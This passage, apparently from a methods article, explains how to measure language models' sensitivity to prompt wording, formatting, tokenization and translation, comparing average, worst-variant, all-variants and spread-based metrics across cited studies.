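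These are correlations, and sentences that are hard to translate may be hard to answer for other reasons. GPT-5.2's labels of where the errors were also matched those of professional translators only moderately. Thellmann and colleagues found that the errors lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts and barely changed their ranking. On this evidence, faulty translations undermine a claim like "this model loses 5 points in French" more than a claim that one model is better than another.

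Comparing models on the same translated items helps separate weak command of a language from bad translation. All the models get the same translation, so if strong models all fail a question, a translation error is the likely cause. If only some models fail, the cause is more likely their weak command of the language. In Tamil, the eight models that Du and colleagues tested from the Qwen3.8 family lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7 on the same items. Translation errors can hardly explain a difference that large. The original Qwen3.8 had the weakness before anyone fine-tuned it for these tasks.

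The effect of culture-bound content is harder to isolate. On a human-translated toxicity test, accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili, whereas accuracy at sorting texts by topic fell very little across languages. The toxicity loss could come from weak Swahili ability or from different norms about what counts as offensive. Accuracy alone doesn't show which, so Swahili speakers would have to review the items and the answer key.

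### The same text in different tokens

A re-encoding can demand a new skill even when a human reader would see no change. Language models normally receive each word in one standard division into tokens, but the same letters can be split in many other ways. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 20 ordinary benchmarks, including multiple-choice exams, trivia and school maths, with the text split either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

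| Performance kept (%) | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The averages hide large differences between models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, single characters lowered Qwen's score by only 3.6 points (from 94.4% to 90.8%) but lowered OLMo's by 49 points (from 85.4% to 36.4%). All three models are small and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the figures mainly show that the effect exists and varies.

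OLMo presumably still has its scientific knowledge, but it has to do a kind of decoding, assembling words from letters, before it can use that knowledge. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) explains robustness to such input by models' ability to recover whole words internally.

A perturbation such as unusual tokenization can also remove the need for an irrelevant skill that the reference version requires. When Zheng and colleagues split the text into single characters, Llama's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. When they grouped the digits of long numbers in threes from the right instead of the left, its accuracy at addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. The standard version of those arithmetic problems therefore also tested how well the model copes with awkwardly grouped digits.

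The size of the change also depends on the language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen's standard tokens for Tamil, Bengali, Telugu and several other languages are already close to single characters. Splitting a question into characters therefore changes very little in Tamil but a great deal in English. A tester who found Qwen more robust to character splitting in Tamil than in English might only have perturbed the Tamil less.

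### Measuring decoding separately

If a model fails coded questions, a tester can find out whether decoding is to blame by asking the model, in a separate run, to write out each question in plain English. The accuracy under the code then splits into two parts:

accuracy = share decoded × accuracy on decoded items + share not decoded × accuracy on the other items

Accuracy on decoded items is meant to show whether the model can still use its knowledge once it has read the question. This measure is subject to selection bias because the items a model decodes are not a random sample. In the invented example below, a model decodes short questions more often than long ones, answers decoded questions exactly as well as plain ones, and gets all other questions wrong.

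| | Items | Right in plain English | Decoded | Right in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36 |
| Long questions | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 50 | 41 |

Accuracy on decoded items is 41 out of 50, or 82%. This is higher than the 70% in plain English because the decoded items are mostly short, and short questions are easier for this model. On the same 50 items in plain English, its accuracy is also 82%. The code therefore does not lower accuracy once the model has decoded the question, and the whole loss of 29 points comes from decoding.

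Comparing models on the items each one decoded brings the bias back. A second model with the same knowledge that decodes only short questions would score 90% on them and look better than the first model because it is worse at decoding. A tester can compare models only on items that every model decoded, but these items are fewer and easier, and the result doesn't measure performance on the rest.

The decoding test needs its own run because writing out the plain question first may help the model answer it. But a model that can decode a question when asked may still fail to decode it when asked only for the answer. The split between decoding and answering therefore helps diagnose where losses arise, but it is a poor replacement for overall accuracy.

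For translations, the equivalent check is to have the model translate the question back into English or answer simple questions about its content. This can reveal weak command of the language but not a translation error, since a model may understand a mistranslated question perfectly and still miss the official answer. Testers often restrict the analysis to items the model solves in English, which also changes the sample. When Thellmann and colleagues did this, the loss associated with translation errors went from 6–8 points to 6–11.

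### Which families can share a score

A report can combine results for changes of separator, spacing and layout into one score, because these changes normally have all three properties. It can include paraphrases in that score if people have checked that they preserve the answer and the information, and it should state who or what wrote them. Questions with typos or deleted words need the same check, and any that fail should be removed before scoring.

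Encodings should have their own score, printed next to the share of items the model decoded. Unusual token splits should also have their own score, at least when the test covers several languages. Translations should have a separate score for each language, and the report should include the name of the translator or translation system and the extent of any human review. Any overall score will depend on the weight given to each family of perturbations and each language, as discussed in a later section.

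The purpose of the test can justify a broader score. A company with Swahili-speaking customers wants to know how often its model answers them correctly, so it needs to count errors caused by the model's weak Swahili. It doesn't want to count errors caused by a translator's mistakes, because its customers write their own questions.

Model Y from the first section fails only under variant D. If D is a new separator, Y has a serious fault that any change of layout could trigger. But if D is a shifted alphabet, Y may only be unable to read a code that few users will ever type. A shared score would hide this difference, because Y's average is the same in both cases.

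## Average, worst variant and correctness under every variant

Models X, Y and Z from the first section all score 75% on average, because an average counts the failures in a score table and ignores where they are. Other summaries keep some of that information by taking a maximum or a minimum along the way. Write s(i, v) for the cell of item i under variant v, and a(v) for the variant accuracy, the average of column v. Then:

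- *overall average* = the average of a(v) over all variants
- *best-variant accuracy* = the largest a(v)
- *worst-variant accuracy* = the smallest a(v)
- *all-variants accuracy* = the average, over all items, of the smallest s(i, v) in the item's row

The smallest cell in a row is 1 only if the whole row is 1, so all-variants accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly under every variant. It takes the minimum first and then averages, while worst-variant accuracy averages first and then takes the minimum. The order matters a great deal:

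| | Average | Best variant | Worst variant | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Model Y | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Model Z | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Worst-variant accuracy separates Y from the other two, and all-variants accuracy separates Z. Telling all three apart takes both.

For any score table,

all-variants accuracy ≤ worst-variant accuracy ≤ overall average

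The smallest cell in a row is at most the cell under any given variant, so averaging over items gives all-variants accuracy ≤ a(v) for every v, including the worst. Worst-variant accuracy is at most the average accuracy over variants, because the smallest of several numbers is never above their average.

A model's all-variants accuracy, the share of items it gets right under every variant, can be far below its accuracy on the worst variant. Suppose a model scores 95% under each of 20 variants. Its all-variants accuracy is 95% if it misses the same 5% of items every time, but 0% if it misses a different 5% each time with no overlap, because the misses then cover all the items. An evaluator can't calculate all-variants accuracy from the accuracy under each variant, so anyone who wants it has to keep the result for each item under each variant.

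### Matching the summary to the user

Best-variant accuracy is the relevant figure for a company that sorts news articles by sentiment, because it can try twenty instructions and use the best one for every article. A customer who uses a model through somebody else's form can't change the layout. Worst-variant accuracy is the lowest accuracy that customer could get, and the overall average is what to expect if every layout is equally likely. A pharmacy's chatbot gets the same question about two medicines in many wordings, and a wrong answer to any of them could do harm, so all-variants accuracy is the closest match.

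Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued early on that the purpose of an evaluation should decide the metric. They tested 20 models, all now obsolete, on 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks they had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instruction, which gave about 200 versions per task. They recommend best-variant accuracy, which they call MaxP, to developers building one particular application, and the overall average, AvgP, to developers presenting a new model. For a platform that offers many different tasks they propose a Combined Performance Score:

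CPS = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP))

The choice of metric changed which models ranked highest. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest MaxP, 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. A developer willing to search for a good instruction would have picked one of them, but both would have performed poorly for anyone else. Their CPS works out to about 0.32 and 0.30.

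The CPS separates models X, Y and Z no better than the average does, since all three get 0.75. It can also fall when a model improves. For example, a model that scores 50% under 99 instructions and 90% under one more has an average of 50.4% and a CPS of 0.9 × 0.604, or 0.54. If the best score alone rises to 100%, the CPS drops to about 0.51, because the wider gap between best and average lowers it more than the higher best score raises it. Reporting MaxP and AvgP side by side avoids this and takes no more room.

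Best-variant accuracy also tends to be too high. Mizrahi and colleagues scored each instruction on 100 questions, so a result near 50% could easily be off by five points, and the highest of 200 such results is probably partly due to luck. They advise developers to confirm the chosen instruction on fresh questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that small fluctuations can reorder prompts whose averages are close. Luck also affects the lowest result, so worst-variant accuracy tends to be too low.

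### The worst wording of each question

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) focus on the minimum score across paraphrases, which none of Mizrahi and colleagues' metrics measures. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a set of realistic user requests, then reviewed and corrected the paraphrases by hand. Because such requests have no single right answer, a judge model (GPT-4 Turbo) compared each response with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's response was better. A score of 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo.

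Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18% over the eleven wordings. Cao and colleagues also averaged its lowest score on each request, which gave 9.38%, and its highest, which gave 54.86%. Depending on the wording, the model could look better than GPT-4 Turbo or very poor. Some of that gap may come from variation between runs or in the judge's estimates, since the lowest of eleven noisy scores tends to be below their average even if the wording has no effect.

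Cao and colleagues call the 9.38% "worst prompt performance", but it corresponds to all-variants accuracy, not worst-variant accuracy, because they take the minimum within each request. Names for these measures are inconsistent across papers. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) uses "worst accuracy" for the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly in every tested order of the options. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calls the corresponding share over paraphrases "strict" accuracy. HELM and ReCode, two evaluation suites covered in a later section, also take their worst case within each item. Readers should check which minimum a "worst-case" score uses, since Model X has a worst-variant accuracy of 75% and an all-variants accuracy of 0%.

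### How much the variant averages hide

Sadrieh measures how far the two kinds of worst case come apart, using two spans:

local span = average over items of (highest score in the row − lowest score in the row)

global span = highest variant accuracy − lowest variant accuracy

With right-or-wrong scoring, the local span is the share of items that the model gets right under some variants and wrong under others. The global span can't exceed it. The average of the rows' lowest scores is at most the worst-variant accuracy, as shown above, and by the same argument the average of the rows' highest scores is at least the best-variant accuracy. Sadrieh then defines

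interaction fraction = 1 − global span ÷ local span

A fraction of 0 means that the same variant is best, and the same variant worst, for every item whose score changes. A fraction near 1 means that the good and bad variants differ from item to item, and the differences cancel in the column averages. Model Y's global and local spans are both 1, so its fraction is 0. Model X has a global span of 0 and a local span of 1, so its fraction is 1. Model Z's spans are both 0, so its fraction is undefined.

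Sadrieh fine-tuned four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 datasets, each with 5 to 15 human-written prompt templates. The interaction fraction averaged 54%, so comparing the best and worst templates would miss more than half of the variation on individual questions. The fraction was above 70% on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, because a few templates did badly on nearly all its items.

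The 54% is a share of the span, and the share of the variance could differ. The scores mostly measured how much of the reference answer's text the model reproduced, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could lose points. The fraction was also lower for the larger model in each family, falling from 65.6% to 40.5% between the two Qwen models but only from 56.8% to 53.4% between the two Llamas. The 54% figure therefore may not hold for a frontier model.

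*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence, though it argues for the opposite conclusion. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark models' answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with every question in 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, which they take as a sign that templates have minimal impact. On the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the template. The figure was 48% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Average accuracy can also stay almost the same across templates while the correctness of individual answers changes. On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a point between templates, yet 14% of the marked questions changed.

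### The case for reporting a worst case

A developer can test several instructions against an answer key and keep the best one, but a user has no answer key and types a question only once. Cao and colleagues checked whether anyone could predict which wording to avoid. The seven models they tested almost never shared the same worst wording of a request. Perplexity didn't help either, since wordings with higher perplexity did better about as often as they did worse. Llama-2-70B-chat, shown its own best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would help it more, picked the better one 58.92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A user therefore gets no warning that a wording will do badly, and an average doesn't show how bad the result can be.

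*UGMathBench* (2025) gives a different argument for all-variants accuracy, which is that a model with a proper method would solve every version of a problem. It contains undergraduate maths problems in several versions with different numbers, and counts a problem as solved only if the model solves all of them. Changing the numbers is a bigger intervention than changing the layout, because it also changes the answer, so the argument is if anything stronger for layout changes.

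All-variants accuracy also gives little credit for guessing. A model that guesses independently among four options on each variant averages 25%, but with four variants it gets all of them right on only 0.4% of items (0.25 to the fourth power). Under the most generous summary, the share of items correct under at least one variant, the same model would score 68%. When a model misses an item in the original wording but gets it right in a paraphrase, *Same Question, Different Answers* describes this as knowledge revealed only by paraphrasing, but some of these correct answers will be lucky guesses.

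### Objections and replies

The worst-variant score depends on which variants the tester included. Adding one shifted alphabet to nineteen ordinary layouts can lower worst-variant accuracy from 90% to 0% without any change in the model. The lowest score among the tested wordings is an *upper* bound on the lowest score among all possible wordings, since some untested wording may be worse, though Cao and colleagues describe their worst score as a lower bound on performance. The right response is to name the domain of variants, as Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness suggests. Evaluators can publish a fixed set of variants, run every model on exactly that set, and report the result as the worst of these variants. They can also compute the worst score within each family of variants, so that a code such as a shifted alphabet does not determine the score for layouts.

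A minimum also can't rise when a tester adds variants. Cao and colleagues show this for Llama-2-70B-chat by averaging over every possible subset of their eleven wordings:

| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score (%) | 29.18 | 21.01 | 15.40 | 11.19 | 9.38 |

They reply that the score changes a lot at first and then levels off, so ten paraphrases are enough. The score does flatten in percentage points, since the eleventh wording lowers it by only 0.55. But each doubling of the number of wordings lowered the score by 27 or 28%, and the last doubling removed as large a share as the first. These figures give no sign of a floor. The same model would score 15.40 in a test with four wordings and 11.19 in a test with eight, so two all-variants scores are comparable only if the number of variants is the same. Fixing the variant set also ensures this. If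 two tests already differ in size, the evaluator can average over subsets of equal size, as Cao and colleagues did. One of the curves in a later section uses the same idea.

Worst-variant accuracy depends less on the number of variants than all-variants accuracy does. If all layouts are about equally hard, adding more lowers worst-variant accuracy only through chance fluctuations. However, a single faulty variant can distort it much more than the average. Suppose a model scores 90% under each of 19 variants, and a scoring error gives it 0% under the twentieth. The average drops to 85.5%, which looks plausible, while worst-variant and all-variants accuracy both drop to zero.

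*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a test on ARC-Challenge in which one prompt told models to reason step by step, but the scoring program read only the first character of each reply. Apparent accuracy fell by 72 to 88% in all five models, since a reply that begins with reasoning rarely begins with the right letter. Two separate repairs to the scoring recovered 93.8% and 102.7% of the loss. Without them, every model's worst-variant score would have been the result of a scoring bug.

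Hua and colleagues found the same kind of fault on a larger scale. When they scored Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answer options, a common automatic method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% over 12 templates. When another language model instead read Gemma-2's written answers and compared them with the key, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point. (They give the new range as 17 points, which is impossible for twelve numbers with so small a standard deviation; 1.7 would fit.) Human markers mostly agreed with the judge model, so a worst-variant accuracy of 25% would have reflected the scoring method rather than Gemma-2's robustness.

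The wording can also be at fault. About 10% of the instructions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for Mizrahi and colleagues on one benchmark, and 16% on another, were wrong for the task. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models, so Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that testers can skip the manual check. That is reasonable for the maximum and the average, the metrics they used. But the unfiltered set contained around 26 faulty instructions per task, and the minimum score would very likely have come from one of them.

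All-variants accuracy is also sensitive to smaller faults, since one damaged question is enough to make the model fail an item. Suppose each variant makes a random 2% of the questions unanswerable. A perfect model would still score 98% under every variant, but its all-variants accuracy over 20 variants would be about 67%, because only 0.98^20 of the items would escape damage.

A tester can check the validity of the lowest-scoring variant by reading a sample of the responses and rescoring them by a second method. As with translated questions, a failure that all models share suggests a fault in the test, though the models may all just be bad at reading a code. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) presents each question in four formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended, with three paraphrases per format. A format counts as solved if the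 model answers at least two of the three paraphrases correctly, and the strictest score is the share of items solved in all four formats. One bad paraphrase therefore can't make an item fail, but a bug that affects a whole format still can.

A tester who inspects variants only where a favoured model did badly will find faults only there, and removing the faulty variants will raise that model's score. Testers should therefore set the rules for removal before comparing models, and the report should list the removed variants with their original scores. With such rules and a fixed variant set, the minimum is a sound figure to report alongside the average, but a minimum over whatever paraphrases a language model happened to produce is hard to interpret.

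### The same answer and the correct answer

People also use "consistency" for robustness, but it can mean something different from all-variants accuracy. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of Morocco. If it answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German, it is consistent but wrong both times, because the capital is Rabat.

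Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, define a weaker notion, consistency, as the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of a problem. Two different wrong answers count as consistent. With two different variants drawn at random, Models X and Y both score 50%, because each of their items has three correct answers and one wrong one, so three of the six possible pairs match. Model Z scores 100%, as would a model that got everything wrong.

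The planet question shows how the three notions differ:

| Answers under four variants | Same answer | Same correctness | Correct under all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Mercury, Mercury, Mercury | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Venus, Venus, Venus, Venus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Venus, Mars, Earth, Neptune | No | Yes | No |
| Mercury, Mercury, Mercury, Venus | No | No | No |

A score table of ones and zeros can't distinguish the middle two rows. *POSIX* (2024) makes this objection to every measure based on accuracy, since a model that repeats one mistake is less sensitive to wording than a model that makes a new mistake each time. Both models fail a user who needs the right planet, but the difference helps in diagnosis. A model that always answers Venus has probably learned something false about the solar system, whereas one that names four planets is probably guessing.

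Perfect consistency doesn't guarantee a better average. Cao and colleagues tried a voting method that averages a model's next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings of a request, so the response is the same whichever wording the user typed. This helped Llama-2-70B-chat, whose score for every wording became 31.36%, slightly above the old average of 29.18%. The 13B version also became fully consistent, but its average fell from 23.97% to 17.26%.

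Consistency has the practical advantage of needing no answer key. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) proposes a sensitivity measure for classification tasks that tracks how predictions change across rephrasings and works without correct labels. Consistency can also set an upper limit on all-variants accuracy. If a question has only one correct answer, a model that is right under every variant must give the same answer each time, so all-variants accuracy can't exceed the share of items with the same answer throughout. Suppose a company puts each of 1,000 real customer questions of this kind in five wordings and gets matching answers on 820. Without knowing any of the correct answers, it knows that its model is right under all five wordings on at most 82% of the questions. The comparison has to count different spellings of the same answer, such as Marrakesh and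 Marrakesch, as a match, or the limit will come out too low.

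## Spread and variance across variants, and the share due to noise

Besides averages and minimums, evaluators report how much a model's results change from one variant to another. Some measures of this change use the column averages of the score table and others use its rows, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

With V variants, the two common column measures are:

- *spread* = the highest variant accuracy − the lowest variant accuracy
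- *standard deviation across variants* = √(the average of (a(v) − overall average)²)

Variant accuracies of 60, 70 and 80% have a spread of 20 points and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Spread, which Sadrieh calls global span, depends only on the highest and lowest accuracies, while the standard deviation depends on all of them.

The row measures start from p(i), the share of variants under which the model answers item i correctly. The variance of correctness on that item is p(i) × (1 − p(i)). This is 0 if the model is always right or always wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model is right half the time.

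- *within-item variance* = the average of p(i) × (1 − p(i)) over all items
- *PromptSensiScore* = the share of pairs of variants in which the model is right under one and wrong under the other, averaged over all items

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, introduced the PromptSensiScore because the average for each prompt template can stay level while the model's success on individual questions changes. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, still use it as the yardstick for a theoretical measure of their own. For right-or-wrong answers it adds nothing to the within-item variance, because

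PromptSensiScore = 2V ÷ (V − 1) × within-item variance

For answers scored as right or wrong, the PromptSensiScore equals one minus the consistency that Srikanth and colleagues defined. The two measures differ only for graded answers, where the PromptSensiScore averages the absolute difference between two scores.

### The running example again

The variance of all the cells in a score table is A × (1 − A), where A is the overall average. It splits exactly into two parts:

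total variance = variance of p(i) between items + within-item variance

The *within-item share* is the within-item variance divided by the total variance. Models X, Y and Z all average 75%, so each has a total variance of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875.

| | Spread (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Within-item variance | PromptSensiScore | Within-item share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 1 |
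| Model Y | 100 | 43.3 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X and Z have the same spread, although X gets each item wrong under one variant, which differs between items, and Z is unaffected by the variant. X and Y have the same within-item share, although X does equally well under all four variants and Y gets every item wrong under one of them.

The within-item variance can itself be split:

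within-item variance = (standard deviation across variants)² + interaction

The interaction part is large when different variants suit different items. For Model Y it is zero, because the squared standard deviation, 0.433² = 0.1875, equals the whole within-item variance. For Model X the standard deviation is zero and the interaction is 0.1875. Reporting the standard deviation next to the within-item variance therefore distinguishes all three models, and both numbers come from the same table.

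### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar and colleagues defined spread for prompt formats in 2023 and built FormatSpread, a tool that estimates it. Spread is hard to measure directly because doing so takes so many model answers. A task with 320 plausible formats and 1,000 questions would need 320,000 answers, nearly all of them for formats that are neither the best nor the worst.

FormatSpread uses a fixed number of model answers, half to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. It chooses which formats to test by Thompson sampling. For each format, the program keeps a probability distribution for the accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far. In each round of the search for the best format, it draws one random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution.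 A format with 15 right answers out of 20 is therefore likely to be tested on many more questions than one with 2 out of 20. The search for the worst format starts with the distributions from the first search and tests the format with the lowest draw in each round.

With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, or 160 per format on average, this search came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the answers equally among the formats missed it by 4 points. For this comparison, Sclar and colleagues took the two formats each method had picked and scored them again on all the data, which reduces the effect of luck on the highest and lowest scores.

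The measured spreads are now dated. They reached 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B and about 88 on LLaMA-2-70B. The median spread over ten randomly chosen formats was 7.5 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats, with one task at 56. Sclar and colleagues call the ten-format figures a lower bound, since adding formats cannot narrow the spread. They expected the spread to increase by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks when the sample grew from 10 formats to 20.

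Later models showed less spread, but Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, still found 8 to 10 points on some tasks for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, both since superseded. They also tested eight smaller models on 52 tasks under two scoring methods. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats averaged 16 points when the model's written answer had to match the key exactly, but 1.5 points when they took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability. Hua and colleagues had traced a similar inflation to probability-based scoring, so either automatic method can inflate the spread, and a reported spread depends on the scoring method as well as the model.

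### Ten small models in May 2026

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* gives spreads for ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. Each figure compares four variants on 500 questions: a paraphrase, a reordered instruction, a version with three worked examples, and a version that leaves the task implicit. The figures exclude the audit's fifth variant, which has the first-character scoring fault. The table shows three of the five benchmarks. SST-2 is a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and MMLU-Pro is a harder exam with ten options per question.

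| Spread (points) | SST-2 | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.2 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 29.6 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 39.8 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.0 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.6 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 91.6 | 56.8 | 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
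| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

Bigger models did not have reliably smaller spreads. The rank correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the benchmarks. With only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate relation could easily have gone unnoticed. Zhuo and colleagues also found mixed results in 2024. Llama3-70B was the least sensitive of their eight models, but three Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive.

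The table supports naming the benchmark whenever a model is called robust, because how steady a model is relative to the others changes between benchmarks. Mistral-7B has the second-largest spread on SST-2 and the smallest on MMLU-Pro. Qwen-2.5-7B is among the steadiest models on ARC-Challenge and among the least steady on MMLU-Pro.

Two features of the design make some of the spreads hard to interpret. Worked examples give a model more information about the task, so a gain from them does not come only from the change in form. DeepSeek-R1-7B learned from a model that reasons at length before it answers, but the audit marks multiple-choice questions by the first character of the reply. Its 56.8-point spread on ARC-Challenge may have the same cause as the fault in the excluded variant.

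### How much of the variance Brittlebench assigns to the prompt

Romanou and colleagues use the within-item share as their main measure and call it *brittleness*. For a model tested on several benchmarks, they add up the variances before dividing:

brittleness = sum of within-item variances ÷ sum of total variances

They tested two commercial and six open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with 15 perturbations in the four groups described earlier: word-level changes, padding, added context and paraphrases. For each group, they report the *drop* from the original question to the worst perturbation in the group and the *range* from the best version to the worst. Here are the averages of both over the four groups, and the group that caused each model's largest drop.

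| | Original accuracy (%) | Average drop (points) | Average range (points) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 2.58 | 2.95 | 6.49 (words) |
| GPT-5 | 73.97 | 5.13 | 5.33 | 9.32 (words) |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 7.54 (words) |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 6.63 | 6.65 | 16.47 (padding) |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 4.60 | 4.71 | 9.27 (words) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 4.23 | 4.33 | 7.49 (words) |
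| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 5.72 | 6.85 | 10.51 (padding) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 11.45 | 12.71 | 21.61 (padding) |

The drops and ranges are nearly identical because the range counts the original question as one of the versions, although Romanou and colleagues define it as a difference between perturbations. The range exceeds the drop only when accuracy is higher under some perturbation than on the original. GPT-5's accuracy under the three kinds of paraphrase was 69.14, 68.31 and 69.42%, a spread of 1.1 points, but its reported range is 5.66 points because its accuracy on the original questions was 73.97%. GPT-5 lost about five points under each kind of paraphrase, and a spread over the paraphrases alone would not show this loss. A report should therefore say whether its spread includes the reference version.

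The ranges also match differences between accuracies that Romanou and colleagues had already averaged over the six benchmarks. If a perturbation raises accuracy on one benchmark and lowers it on another, the effects cancel in the average, so the spread on a single benchmark is typically larger.

Some of the largest drops may not be due to a lack of knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.87% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt, and 10.67% when the prompt also contained worked examples. Guessing among four or five options would give 20 to 25%. The 10.67% score suggests that the scoring program could not read an answer in many replies, since it accepted only an option letter inside a particular tag.

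Perturbations account for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and for more than about 25% in the commercial ones. The within-item share exceeds one half on MMLU and on the hard science questions of GPQA, while differences between items dominate on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues read a high share as a sign that models have become similarly competent at the task, so that the form of the prompt is what still separates them. On GPQA, the high share could also arise because models are unsure of most answers and close to guessing, so that a small change in the prompt can easily change their answers.

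Readers can also easily mistake "half the variance" for "half the questions". The share depends on how much the items differ in difficulty for the model as well as on how often its answers change. Suppose two models both have a within-item variance of 0.024, so their correctness changes equally often. One averages 95% accuracy, so its total variance is 0.0475 and its share is about 50%. The other averages 50%, so its total variance is 0.25 and its share is about 10%. Reports should therefore give the within-item variance alongside the share.

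Romanou and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that they ran each model only once per item and perturbation. If a model can give different answers to the same prompt, that variation is counted in the within-item variance and looks like an effect of the prompt. In an appendix they divide the variance into parts for items, prompts and repeated runs, but with a single run they cannot separate the last two. Their prompt component is therefore an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations. They assume that variation between runs is small because they used nearly deterministic settings.

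### Steady failure and uneven improvement

As with consistency, a model can score well on all these measures even if it is consistently wrong. In the May 2026 audit, Mistral-7B had the smallest spread on MMLU-Pro, at 1.4 points, but its average accuracy there was 27.5%.

Very high or very low accuracy forces the measures down. The within-item variance can't exceed the total variance, A × (1 − A), which shrinks as the average accuracy A approaches 0 or 100%. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that a PromptSensiScore below 0.1 indicates high robustness. With their 12 prompts, the score can be at most 24/11 × A × (1 − A). A model that averages 96% or 4% therefore can't score above 0.084, so it falls below the threshold however its errors are distributed.

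Spread and standard deviation can also increase when a model improves under every variant. Suppose version 1 of a model scores 70% under each of three variants, and version 2 scores 72%, 80% and 90%. The spread rises from 0 to 18 points and the standard deviation from 0 to 7.4. Yet version 2 scores higher under every variant, so it dominates version 1, and a user facing any of these variants would prefer it. A developer minimising spread would reject version 2, or could reduce its spread to 0 by making it worse on the two variants where it does best.

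Spread is useful next to an average or a minimum because it describes how misleading a result from one format can be, but it is a poor basis for ranking models on its own. If a company compares two prompts for its product, a model whose accuracy depends heavily on format can make the comparison meaningless. An operator who plans around 90% accuracy will also be unpleasantly surprised by 72%, but only because they didn't know about the 72%. Reporting the worst-variant accuracy would give them more information than reporting the spread.

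### How noise creates spread

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the variant, and every answer is a fresh toss of the coin. The variants make no difference, so the true spread is zero. But the accuracy measured under one variant has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of several such results. For draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap is 3.08 standard deviations with ten draws and 4.50 with fifty. So even if form has no effect, the expected spread is about 15 points over 10 variants and 22 over 50.

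| Expected spread from chance alone (points) | 4 variants | 10 variants | 20 variants | 50 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items | 10 | 15 | 19 | 22 |
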